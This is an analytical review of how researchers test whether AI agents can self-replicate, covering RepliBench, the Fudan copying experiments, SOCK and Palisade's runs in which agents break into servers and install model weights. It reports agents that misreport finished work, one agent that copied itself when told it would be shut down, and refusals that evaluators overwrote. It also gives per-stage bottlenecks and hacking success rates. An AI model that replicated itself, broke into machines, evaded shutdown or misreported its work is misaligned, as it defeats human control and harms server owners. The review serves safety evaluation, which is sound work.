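# Testing Whether an AI System Can Complete the Whole Chain of Self-Replication

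## What has to be copied for an AI system to reproduce?

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer, without a person doing any of the work, and that copy can go on to do the same. Programs that spread from machine to machine have existed since the 1970s, and most are small files that run on whatever machine they reach. A present-day AI system is harder to copy because it has several parts, the largest of which can fill a hundred gigabytes or more, and it needs suitable hardware. Researchers have studied the possibility of self-replication since 2023, mostly out of concern about control. Defenders can stop a program on one server by switching the server off, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that they would have to disable every copy of a system that spreads by itself.

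### The parts of a working system

Most people think of the model as the part to be copied. A large language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. The weights of one such model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes. Other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

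Weights are data and do nothing while stored on a disk. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. It requires software that loads the weights into memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU), and does the arithmetic that turns a piece of text into its continuation. Getting inference to work is a separate hurdle from copying the weights. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to break into a test server and install a Qwen model there. In the 37 attempts where Claude did not refuse, the weights reached the new machine 32 times, but only 6 attempts ended with a model on that machine that answered requests.

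A model that answers requests only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. This code can be very simple. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop and calls the harness "scaffolding". The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model writes its next action. The harness carries out that action, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which then writes another action.

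Memory matters because a model can take in only so much text at once. On a long task, the early findings no longer fit, so many harnesses save notes to files and feed them back when relevant. The last thing to copy is the instructions. When Air and colleagues ran a chain of copies across four machines, each copy forwarded the original prompt to the next. A copy with the weights and harness but no prompt would have been able to work, but would have done nothing until someone gave it instructions.

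The payload is whatever the system transfers to the new machine, which can include weights, harness, instructions, and memory. A replica is a copy that runs on another machine and can act without its parent. Copying a weight file transfers part of a payload but does not by itself create a replica.

### The chain, link by link

To get from one machine to the next, a system has to complete a series of steps, each of which depends on what the previous one produced.

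| Link | What it requires | What the next link receives |
|---|---|---|
| Find a machine | A way to search a network or a rental market, and to tell what hardware is on offer | An address and some idea of what the machine can run |
| Gain the right to run code there | A security weakness or a valid password; or, for renting, money and an account | Access with enough privileges to install software |
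| Transfer the payload | Network capacity, disk space and a source for the files | The files, in place on the new machine |
| Start inference | Enough memory, a suitable processor and software that matches it | A model that answers requests |
| Start the agent | A harness, instructions and working tools | A replica that acts without its parent |
| Repeat | Everything the parent had at the start, and a further machine within reach | The same chain, one machine further on |

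The first link constrains all the later ones because the chain needs a machine that is both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. A home router may be easy to break into but have far too little memory for a large model, while a server with good GPUs may be well secured. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test this, since their prompt gave the agent the name of its target.

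A system that rents a machine doesn't need to find a security weakness, but it does need money and must pass any checks the hosting company makes on new customers. The parent can send the weights directly, or the new machine can download them from a public site, as happened without prompting in a minority of successful runs at Palisade. Either way, the replica ends up with its own weights. Downloading spares the parent a very large upload, but the chain then depends temporarily on a website that somebody else runs.

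The fourth and fifth links are easy to confuse when reading results. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful once the model on the new machine answered requests. They used a stricter criterion only in their chain experiments, where the replica itself had to launch an agent against a further target. Both criteria are reasonable, but readers should check which one researchers mean by "replicated."

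A hop is one step of the chain, from a machine the system holds to the next one. A replica's generation is the number of hops between it and the original system, so a copy of a copy is in generation two. Small failure rates compound over successive links and hops. Suppose that each of the first five links succeeds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it succeeded. A whole hop then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Three hops in a row succeed with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, if the replicas are as competent as the original.

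### Replicators, worms and self-spreading prompts

The payload's contents depend on where the model runs. A weight-based replicator carries its model weights with it and runs them on the machines it reaches. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describe the weights as part of the malware payload, whether the system brings them along or downloads them again. The weight files are large, and running the model takes memory on every machine, but the replica can run without any company's permission.

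An API-based replicator copies its harness, instructions and memory, but sends requests to a model hosted by a provider through an application programming interface (API). Its payload can be little more than a few text files and code that anyone can download, and almost any computer can run it. This makes the fourth link of the chain almost unnecessary, but the replicator needs a working account that someone is paying for. The provider can close that account or inspect the requests, which gives defenders a point of control that they don't have with a weight-based replicator.

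An AI system's model provider can also be one of its victims. In the experimental worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), captured machines with GPUs host the model and answer queries from weaker captured machines. In the Palisade experiments, the Claude and GPT models could not transfer their own weights, which sit on company servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. A successful run therefore produced a working Qwen model, not another copy of Claude or GPT. This is good evidence about whether an AI system can install a model on a captured machine, but it is replication only in a loose sense. A test should state beforehand what would count as a copy of the same system.

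Both kinds of replicator can behave like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human input, but they differ from conventional worms, which carry fixed code. WannaCry, a conventional worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, and patched machines were safe from that route. Guan and colleagues call fixed code of this kind "encoded logic" and contrast it with "generated logic", where a language model examines each machine and then works out an approach to it. Patching one flaw does not stop such a system from looking for others.

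Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, already ran on many kinds of hardware. Its range was limited because people had to do some work for each new type of chip, if only to recompile the program. Bailey thinks AI would change who does that work, and therefore the economics of attack and defence, more than it would create a new kind of harm. That seems right about the damage a botnet does. His point matters less to whether a system can continue once its makers stop helping, because a worm that relies on people to adapt it to new types of chip can't spread to them after those people leave.

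A self-spreading prompt is smaller still. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) wrote text that spread among AI email assistants, which look up stored messages and add them to the model's input before it drafts a reply. The text made the model repeat it in the output, so it went out with the next email and into the next assistant's store. *AgentWorm* (2026) extends the idea from simplified email assistants to OpenClaw, a platform on which many people run their own AI agents. In both cases only text is copied. The victim has already supplied the model, harness, computer and account, and the infected agent remains the victim's. An API-based replicator, by comparison, has to set up and start its own harness.

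### Ability, inclination and who starts it

Experiments on replication mostly test capability (whether a system can replicate) rather than propensity (whether it tries to without being told to). Kinniment and colleagues took care to keep the two separate. GPT-4 and Claude, the models in their agents, sometimes refused a task. A human overseer would then replace the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue.

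Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate and left refusals out of the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a responding copy in 9 of the 47 runs in which it complied (19%). It refused in another 77 runs, so its success rate over all 124 is 7%. The higher figure is the better guide to capability, since a determined user can reword a request or retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. Neither figure measures propensity, which is what a system does when nobody has told it to replicate, because the agents were given that instruction in every run.

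The distinction matters because a replicator could get loose in two ways. People might release one deliberately, for crime or espionage. They supply the motive, so the system needs only the capability, and they can pick whichever open-weight model suits them. A system might also start replicating on its own initiative. It would then need the propensity to replicate as well, and the evidence for that so far comes mainly from tests with specific triggers. If its weights were secret, it would also have to copy them off its developer's servers or, as Air and colleagues suggest, find a substitute model.

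### Where the idea came from

Most of this research goes back to the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was formerly called ARC Evals. In a 2023 report for METR, Kinniment and colleagues said that a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

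METR's definition deliberately doesn't require a system to be able to steal its own weights, because METR wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody leaked them. METR was concerned with what a system could do once it was loose, perhaps with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

To measure progress, METR gave four agents twelve tasks, ranging from searching a file system for a password to retraining a small model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest ones. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, point out that METR had not tested replication from end to end. One task was to set up an open model on a rented server and another was to write a language model agent, but no agent had to do both in a single run and then check whether the result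 worked.

In November 2024 METR set out the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues summarize it as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The British AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* later divided the ability to self-replicate into skills that it scores separately. In the experiments of 2026, agents mostly break into machines instead of earning the money to rent them, and researchers now also ask whether the copy can make a further copy.

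### What the test should be a test of

A component test scores one skill that replication needs, while an end-to-end test requires a single run to complete every stage without human help. The argument for end-to-end testing is that the stages depend on different parts of the system. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their results described four particular agents and put no upper limit on the risk from the models inside them, because someone else might fine-tune those models or write a better harness.

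A model's surroundings can help a weak model replicate or hold back a strong one. Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier evaluations chiefly because they lacked information, which a harness can supply, and their worm had stolen GPUs to run on. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model could spread across eight emulated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four out of five trials, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, which was too large for the emulated devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with roughly a hundredth of the parameters, on each device. Models small enough for cheap devices could start inference on a range of hardware but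 could not reliably finish the replication sequence.

In that experiment, no single system passed on both planning and setting up inference. The large model passed on planning and the small ones passed on setting up inference, so scoring the steps separately could suggest that replication on cheap devices is already possible. The test therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, harness, memory, tools and hardware. If someone improves the harness or gives the system access to a bigger machine, the earlier result no longer establishes what the system can do.

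## What do tests of separate skills and of simple copying show?

Researchers can study replication without running the whole chain, either by testing each skill separately or by giving a system a free machine and telling it to copy itself there. Most of the evidence from before 2026 comes from tests like these. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2025 that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Four months earlier, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced that much weaker models could already replicate. Both findings can be right because the two groups set different tasks and gave their agents different starting points.

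### Testing one skill at a time

AISI designed its benchmark, RepliBench, by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method in which the analyst starts from a failure, lists what would have to happen to cause it, and then does the same for each cause. Here the failure is an AI system that replicates across the internet. AISI concluded that such a system would need to obtain model weights, obtain money or computing power, set itself up on new machines, and keep access to them. It divided these four domains into smaller skills, which gave 20 task families containing 86 individual tasks of varying difficulty.

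| Domain | Example of a task | How models did in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a set of weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple security, struggled with more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account, including simulated email and text-message checks | Good at renting machines and handling cryptocurrency, but failed an identity check completely |
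| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies across a network of machines | Struggled to set up robust agents from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to keep access over time |

The agents worked in a closed environment with simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers. Simulation prevents real harm and gives every model the same obstacles. But scores depend partly on how difficult the designers made the simulation, and a real bank or hosting company might be stricter.

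AISI gives its main results as pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a model can score 50% on a task when each attempt has only about a 6.7% chance of success. Pass@10 is reasonable for steps a system can retry unnoticed, such as installing software on a machine it already controls, but less suitable for an identity check that locks the account after a few failures.

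The strongest model in the test, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when given the hardest variants. AISI identifies three remaining weaknesses: passing identity checks ("know your customer" or KYC checks), setting up agents that keep running reliably, and copying weights past realistic defences. It expected scores on the KYC task to rise soon because image generators had improved since the test.

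Recursive Replication is the task family most like the whole chain. The agent has to set up copies of itself across a network, each with a model that answers requests and an agent script that uses that model. AISI then checks whether a copy can do the same task. The task family is part of the replicating onto compute domain, where even the five best models did poorly.

Some low scores may reflect unwillingness instead of inability. The AI Security Institute saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was a simulation, and skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. In other runs, models stopped early despite instructions not to. This complicates any argument that a model is safe because it failed, since users may be able to overcome its reluctance.

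### How the scores have changed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks performance on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The 11 cover all four domains. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Because the 60% is a success rate on a subset of the evaluations, it isn't comparable with Claude's pass@10 result on 15 of 20 families.

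A system's average score across skills can also rise substantially while it remains unable to complete the whole chain, because being very weak at one step is enough to stop it. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were still best at getting computing power and money, and still struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a system would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected.

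These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well the best models perform now. It is also unclear how much such scores show about a system's ability to complete the whole chain, and that would remain unclear even if better models scored higher.

### From the parts to the whole

AISI says that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, at least "under the model we are considering", meaning AISI's breakdown of what replication requires. It explicitly does not claim that a model that can do all the tasks can replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

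Developers can include the argument from failure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But the argument works only if every possible route to self-replication requires the missing skill. Fault trees distinguish between causes that must all occur and causes of which any one is enough. If a system fails at a cause of the second kind, other routes remain open.

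For example, a system may have to pass a KYC check to open a bank account or an account with a large cloud provider, but not if it breaks into machines or a human accomplice has already opened the account. AISI says that the checks would be a significant barrier to models "without human enablers". Copying weights past strong defences is likewise essential for a closed model trying to leave its developer's servers, but irrelevant for an open-weight model.

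The remaining weakness, setting up an agent that runs reliably on a new machine, is harder to avoid because every route to replication has to end with working software. But a person who wanted to release a replicator could write the installation program beforehand and include it in the harness, so that the model would only have to run it. Failure to build a deployment from scratch is therefore good evidence that a system can't replicate using only its own abilities, but weaker evidence that it can't replicate with this kind of help.

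Success on every part leaves a different gap. In a component test, the researchers prepare the starting point of each task. In a chain, the agent starts each step from whatever the previous one left behind, which might include a half-full disk, a wrongly configured server or a mistaken belief about which machine it is using. For a chain of three steps A, B and C, the probability of success is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

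A component test of B measures how often the agent completes B from a prepared start, which may differ from the middle term.

Even if the prepared starts were perfectly realistic, success rates on separate skills would leave a wide range of possible success rates for the whole chain. Suppose a system succeeds at each of four skills 80% of the time. It would complete the chain 80% of the time if its failures all fell in the same runs, about 41% if they were independent, and only 20% if no two fell in the same run. Finding out which case holds requires a test that joins the steps.

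There is direct evidence that combining the steps is difficult in itself. The small models that Zhou and Freeman tested could do many of the steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. AISI saw a similar problem in a biology task, where models could find the DNA sequences they needed but failed to put them together in the right order.

Component tests may also underestimate how often a system can complete the whole chain. Each test usually sets one particular problem, which the agent either solves or fails to solve. An agent working through the whole chain may be able to go back a step, abandon a difficult machine and try an easier one.

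### Telling a system to copy itself

The Fudan group tested the steps of self-replication together but made each one easy. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They gave each model a harness with command-line access. The agent started in a folder that held its own weights, the code of its harness and scripts for starting both. The researchers told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, without explaining how, and did not intervene.

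A trial counted as a success if a new model server and a new agent process, separate from the originals, were running at the end. Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10, and neither model refused in any trial.

The instruction specified "on the local device", and the original and the copy ran on the same computer, which had eight GPUs and enough memory for both. Pan and colleagues had begun with two computers on a local network. They report that a system did copy itself from one to the other, but give no success rate. They then moved to a single isolated machine for security. The widely quoted 50% and 90% are therefore success rates for starting a second instance on a machine the system already occupied, not for copying itself to another machine.

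In three failed trials, Llama never worked out how to replicate. It sometimes did not recognise that a living copy needs a running model, or started a dummy server in place of one. In another failed trial, the agent could not start the new model server, suspected a conflict with an existing process and killed its own model server, which ended the run.

The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, published in March 2025, covered 32 systems built on models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. This time the copy had to run in a new container, an isolated software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The agent received login details for a service that would allot it the container. It then had to log in, transfer its files, install any missing software, and start the model and agent there. The researchers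 left some necessary packages off the installation list so that the agent would have to notice they were missing and find them.

Each system had ten trials, with a limit of two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for the rest. At the end, the researchers checked that the model server and the agent were both running in the new container, and a tester sent the agent a greeting to see whether it responded.

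Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, according to the paper's abstract and results, though its discussion section gives the number as nine. The best, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%. Success correlated with general ability, and no model that averaged 39 or below on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, made a working copy.

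The researchers also made the task harder for Qwen2.5 72B by removing basic software from the target, occupying the network ports it needed or leaving too little disk space. They report successful runs in which the agent installed the missing tools, stopped other services and deleted files on the target to make room. These runs show that the agent could do more than follow a fixed sequence, but the researchers give no success rates, so its reliability is unclear.

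In another scenario, the researchers notified an agent that its old version would be permanently shut down for an upgrade, and the agent copied itself to another container without being explicitly told to replicate. But they had also told it to try to maintain the system's "persistent operation" and preserve ongoing processes, and making a copy is a fairly natural way to follow that instruction. A single trial of this kind is weak evidence of what a system would do without such a prompt.

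### Thirty routine steps

One objection is that this is ordinary system administration. A typical successful run took about thirty steps, mostly tasks such as listing files, copying a folder, installing a package and starting a server. The researchers supplied the hardware and the access, and nobody tried to stop the agent. They also ran only ten trials per system.

The first experiment ran too few trials to establish that Qwen was better than Llama at copying itself. Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials (95% confidence interval from about 56% to nearly 100%) and Llama in 5 of 10 (about 19% to 81%). If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in seven. The small number of trials matters less for the main claim, that such systems *can* copy themselves, because one genuine success is enough to show that. However, a system that succeeds a quarter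 of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of experiments, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have been able to copy themselves.

Earlier evaluations had found that models failed at this kind of routine work, which weakens the objection that the steps were routine. The 2025 paper lists the reasons AI companies and METR had given for poor results, which were that agents got stuck in loops, couldn't diagnose errors, invented facts and made simple mistakes. An agent has to recover from most of these problems to complete thirty easy steps in a row. In one run, three standard tools for checking network ports were missing, so the agent wrote its own program. It needed about seven rounds to get the program working, but only two when it had to check another port later.

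The Fudan group's copying tests were also much closer to replication than earlier ones, because the agent had to install its own model and harness. METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked agents to install some other, usually smaller, model. The paper quotes OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which evaluators read through the passing runs and found that major parts of each task were "left silently incomplete". In several runs, the agent had used an easier model than the one it was supposed to install.

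Of the objections to the Fudan experiments, only the one about access holds. The agents had a suitable machine, valid login details, and a tidy folder containing everything they needed, including the start scripts. This probably explains most of the contrast with RepliBench, where much stronger models struggled to set up agents from scratch. The Fudan experiments showed that mid-sized open models from 2024 could start a copy of a well-packaged system on hardware they were allowed to use. They did not test whether a system could obtain the hardware, which METR's definition of autonomous replication requires, or whether it could gain access to a machine without permission, as Palisade's agents later had to.

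### Putting replication into one number

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures into a single score. It tested eight models on five tasks: copying a program file within a folder, starting a new process, keeping a process running after its parent finishes, scheduling a program to restart, and copying a file into a neighbouring container. The models passed 26 of the 40 model-task pairs (65%).

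Each task then receives an R-score out of 100. The formula multiplies terms for success or partial progress, depth of copying, speed, stealth and quality of reasoning, and reduces the result if the agent uses too many resources. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its five task scores, so one or two scores near zero pull it down.

The rankings don't follow the number of tasks passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last, scoring 7.58 against the leaders' 52.76, because it was slow and exceeded its resource budget on two tasks. Raizada and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures efficiency more than raw capability. Efficiency is worth recording because a slow replicator gives defenders more time, but a score that ranks a model with two passes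 above one with five doesn't show whether a system can replicate. The tasks also involve copying code or a program file, and none requires the agent to transfer a model and run it.

### When does a copy count as a working replica?

All of these tests would accept a copy that might not work by itself. A stricter criterion would count a copy as a working replica only if its model and agent are both running on a separate machine, it continues running after researchers switch the parent off, and it can perform the same task as the parent.

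The copy needs to run on a separate machine because people worry that replication could make an AI system harder to stop, and switching off a shared computer stops both parent and copy. The 2025 Fudan paper distinguishes between independence of process, software environment and hardware. Two processes on one computer have only the first. The container experiment also gave the copy its own software environment and GPU, but both containers ran on one physical server. For safety, researchers may reasonably use virtual machines on a single server, as long as they can cut off one without affecting the other and they state clearly that the machines shared a server.

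Requiring live inference and a running agent rules out stored weights, models that can only answer requests, and dummy servers like the one Llama started.

Switching the parent off shows whether a copy still depends on it. A copied agent might still have its parent's settings and send its requests to the parent's model, in which case it would respond to a greeting only until the parent disappeared. The Fudan group's definition requires that a replica not depend on the original, but the procedure for the main trials does not include shutting the original down. In one case described in their 2024 paper, the researchers added code that prompted the system to replicate when it received a shutdown signal, and the copy was still running after the original had stopped. They give no success rate. A proper test should shut the parent down in every trial and disconnect its whole machine, since the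 copy might also be reading files from it.

The last condition is that the copy does the same task. A greeting only shows that the model and agent can exchange messages. The copy might have broken tools or missing memory, or might be running a smaller model that can chat but do little else. Researchers should give the copy the parent's task with a fresh target and score it the same way. Recursive Replication includes a check of this kind. A variant of the 2024 experiment also included one, in which the agent told its copy to replicate in turn. Both models managed this at least once, though the researchers again give no success rates.

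| Condition | Fudan, 2024 (main trials) | Fudan, 2025 (main trials) | SOCK (copying to another container) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | No, same computer | Partly: new container, same server | Partly: neighbouring container |
| Live inference | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Agent running | Yes | Yes, and answered a greeting | Not required |
| Parent switched off | No | No | No |
| Same task performed | No | No | No |

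For an API-based replicator, the criterion should replace local inference with a connection between the copy and the provider that does not pass through the parent's machine. If the copy uses the parent's account, researchers should record that too, because closing that account would stop both.

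## What changes when the agent must break into the next machine?

In the copying tests described in Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the agents already had access to the target machine. Palisade Research's agents, in its 2026 experiments, began with the address of a machine they could not log in to and had to find a weakness in it before they could copy anything. Most of the Claude and GPT models' failures came after they had broken in, when they had to get a model running on the machine.

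### How Palisade set up the first hop

Each run used two containers on a GPU server, connected by an isolated network. The host container ran the agent, and the target container ran a small, vulnerable web application. So the target was a separate software environment on the same hardware, as in Fudan's 2025 test. Palisade used separate machines only in a later chain experiment.

For the open-weight models, the host also ran the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two H100 GPUs, while the smaller Qwen models needed one A100. For the Claude and GPT models, the host held a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for them to install in place of their own weights. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes this as simulated replication.

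Air and colleagues wrote the target application and planted a single weakness in it, an authentication flaw. The targets for later hops had template injection, SQL injection or broken access control. All four types appear regularly in reports of real vulnerabilities, but these were easy examples with no firewall or intrusion detection protecting them. Each application also stored login details for the computer it ran on. Real web applications rarely do this, so a real attacker would usually need extra steps to get from the application to the computer.

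The prompt included the target's name and address, a list of available tools, the objectives in order and a statement that the agent had full permission to act. It did not include a description of the weakness or how to use it. No human intervened during a run, and the harness approved every command automatically.

For the open-weight models, the prompt also divided the work between two agents. The first had to break in, collect the login details and start the second, which would do the copying. Air and colleagues chose this because one agent doing both jobs could fill up the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt included the second agent's instructions, with blanks for the login details, so the first agent did not have to write them.

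Claude and GPT did both jobs in one session. Their prompts named the Qwen model to install and stated that the target had GPUs and internet access, which an agent outside the laboratory would have to find out for itself.

The prompt's wording varied between runs, with seven framings that presented the task as, for example, a hacking competition or a safety evaluation. The open-weight models also received one of three versions of the copying instructions. One version named the model to copy, while another required the second agent to examine its own setup and reproduce it. The success rates therefore combine runs that had different amounts of help.

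### Where the runs failed

Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones in each run, four for breaking in and four for copying. They separately recorded whether the second agent started. The table covers the 47 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did not refuse.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of runs at the previous stage | Share of all 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 45 | 96% | 96% |
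| Obtained login details | 34 | 76% | 72% |
| Logged in to the target | 31 | 91% | 66% |
| Gained full control | 30 | 97% | 64% |
| *Second agent started* | 15 | 50% | 32% |
| Found the model files on the host | 12 | 80% | 26% |
| Copied the weights to the target | 9 | 75% | 19% |
| Started the model server | 9 | 100% | 19% |
| Model answered requests | 9 | 100% | 19% |

From the point of full control onwards, the arithmetic is

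30/47 × 15/30 × 12/15 × 9/12 × 9/9 = 9/47, or 19%.

Of the 38 failed runs, 17 ended before the agent had full control of the target and 21 ended afterwards. The largest single loss was at the handover, where 15 agents controlled the target but no second agent started. Of the 15 second agents that did start, 12 found the model files. The eight official milestones alone would show only a drop from 30 runs with full control to 12 that found the files, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the agents were bad at finding files.

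Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the second agent started to full context windows and transfers that timed out, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is useful for forecasting because a better harness might fix both problems quickly. But it doesn't change the result for the system they tested, which includes the harness and its limits.

The other models failed in different places:

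| Model | Runs without refusal | Full control | Weights copied | Server started | Model answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 16% |
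| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 33% |

The Claude results are the clearest evidence that breaking in was not the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control in every run but produced a working model in only 2 of 36. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did no better at breaking in but produced a working model in 29 of 36, so all of the improvement from 6% to 81% came after the agent had control of the machine. GPT-5 also broke in almost every time but never started the model server.

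The pattern is weaker for the Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B failed 20 times before gaining full control and 12 times afterwards, so breaking in was the harder part for that model. Once it had control, it started a second agent in 27 of 28 runs and copied the weights in all 27.

Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, with a 33% success rate each. Both samples are small (the 95% confidence intervals run from about 22% to 48% and from about 20% to 50%), and the tasks differed. Qwen3.6-27B was copying itself, while GPT-5.4 was using another harness to install a different model, one with more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B. The results show that a small open-weight model can complete this kind of task fairly often, but not that the two models are equally capable.

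Palisade's test is harder than Fudan's 2025 test at the start of the chain but easier at the end, because a first-hop run could succeed without a running agent. Palisade's prompts asked for a working harness, but some of the 29 successful Opus 4.6 runs may have produced only a model server.

### Harder targets

Palisade's targets were too simple for its results to show how often agents would break into ordinary servers. The Fudan group studied that question separately in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models against 300 servers with real, publicly documented vulnerabilities.

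The researchers chose 30 vulnerabilities in free software, disclosed between 2015 and 2025, each of which lets an attacker run code on the machine. They then built ten servers around each one. Five ran the vulnerable program alongside one program with no known weakness, and the other five ran it alongside three such programs. The agent could waste time on these additional programs, which included databases and mail servers.

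The prompt described the agent as an experienced penetration tester, someone paid to look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. It gave the agent its own address, the target's address, and the goal of getting a shell (command-line access) on the target. The agent had general scanning tools and a standard collection of ready-made exploits, but no information about what the target was running. An attempt ended when the agent had a working shell or reached a limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

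Success rates ranged from 12.0% to 69.3% on the simpler servers and from 10.7% to 68.7% on the busier ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, both at almost 70%, and Qwen2.5 72B did worst. In the Fudan group's first copying experiment, Qwen2.5 72B had started a copy of itself in 9 of 10 trials on a machine it already occupied, so having to break in makes a very large difference for this model.

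Rates also rose with general ability, as measured by LiveBench scores, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the busier ones. The Fudan group had found a similar relationship for copying. Together, these results suggest that developers will tend to improve both skills even if they aren't trying to.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, which count each run separately. Luo and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each server and counted the server as penetrated if any attempt succeeded. A score of 69.3% could therefore mean a success rate per attempt anywhere from 23.1%, if exactly one attempt succeeded on each penetrated server, to 69.3%, if all three did.

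The two tests also measured different skills. Palisade's agents had only basic tools to find a weakness in an application nobody had seen before. In the Fudan test, an agent could succeed by recognising a known program and picking the matching exploit from the collection. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did this with a vulnerability disclosed after its training data ended. Luo and colleagues accurately describe this as exploiting a vulnerability unknown to the model, but the model used an attack that somebody else had already written.

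Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of the failures to inadequate tools and 42% to models using the tools badly. In some cases the collection had no exploit for the vulnerability. Better tools would probably raise the success rates without any change to the models. Each vulnerability appears on ten of the 300 servers, so the results are not fully independent. The published confidence intervals treat the 150 servers in each group as independent and are therefore probably too narrow.

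The test ended when an agent gained a shell on a target. No agent copied anything to a target, and the models ran on other machines throughout. A shell doesn't necessarily come with administrator rights, and Luo and colleagues say a larger attack would require the agent to gain further privileges and move through the network. They suggest an agent could install a small version of itself on each captured machine and continue from there, but they did not test this.

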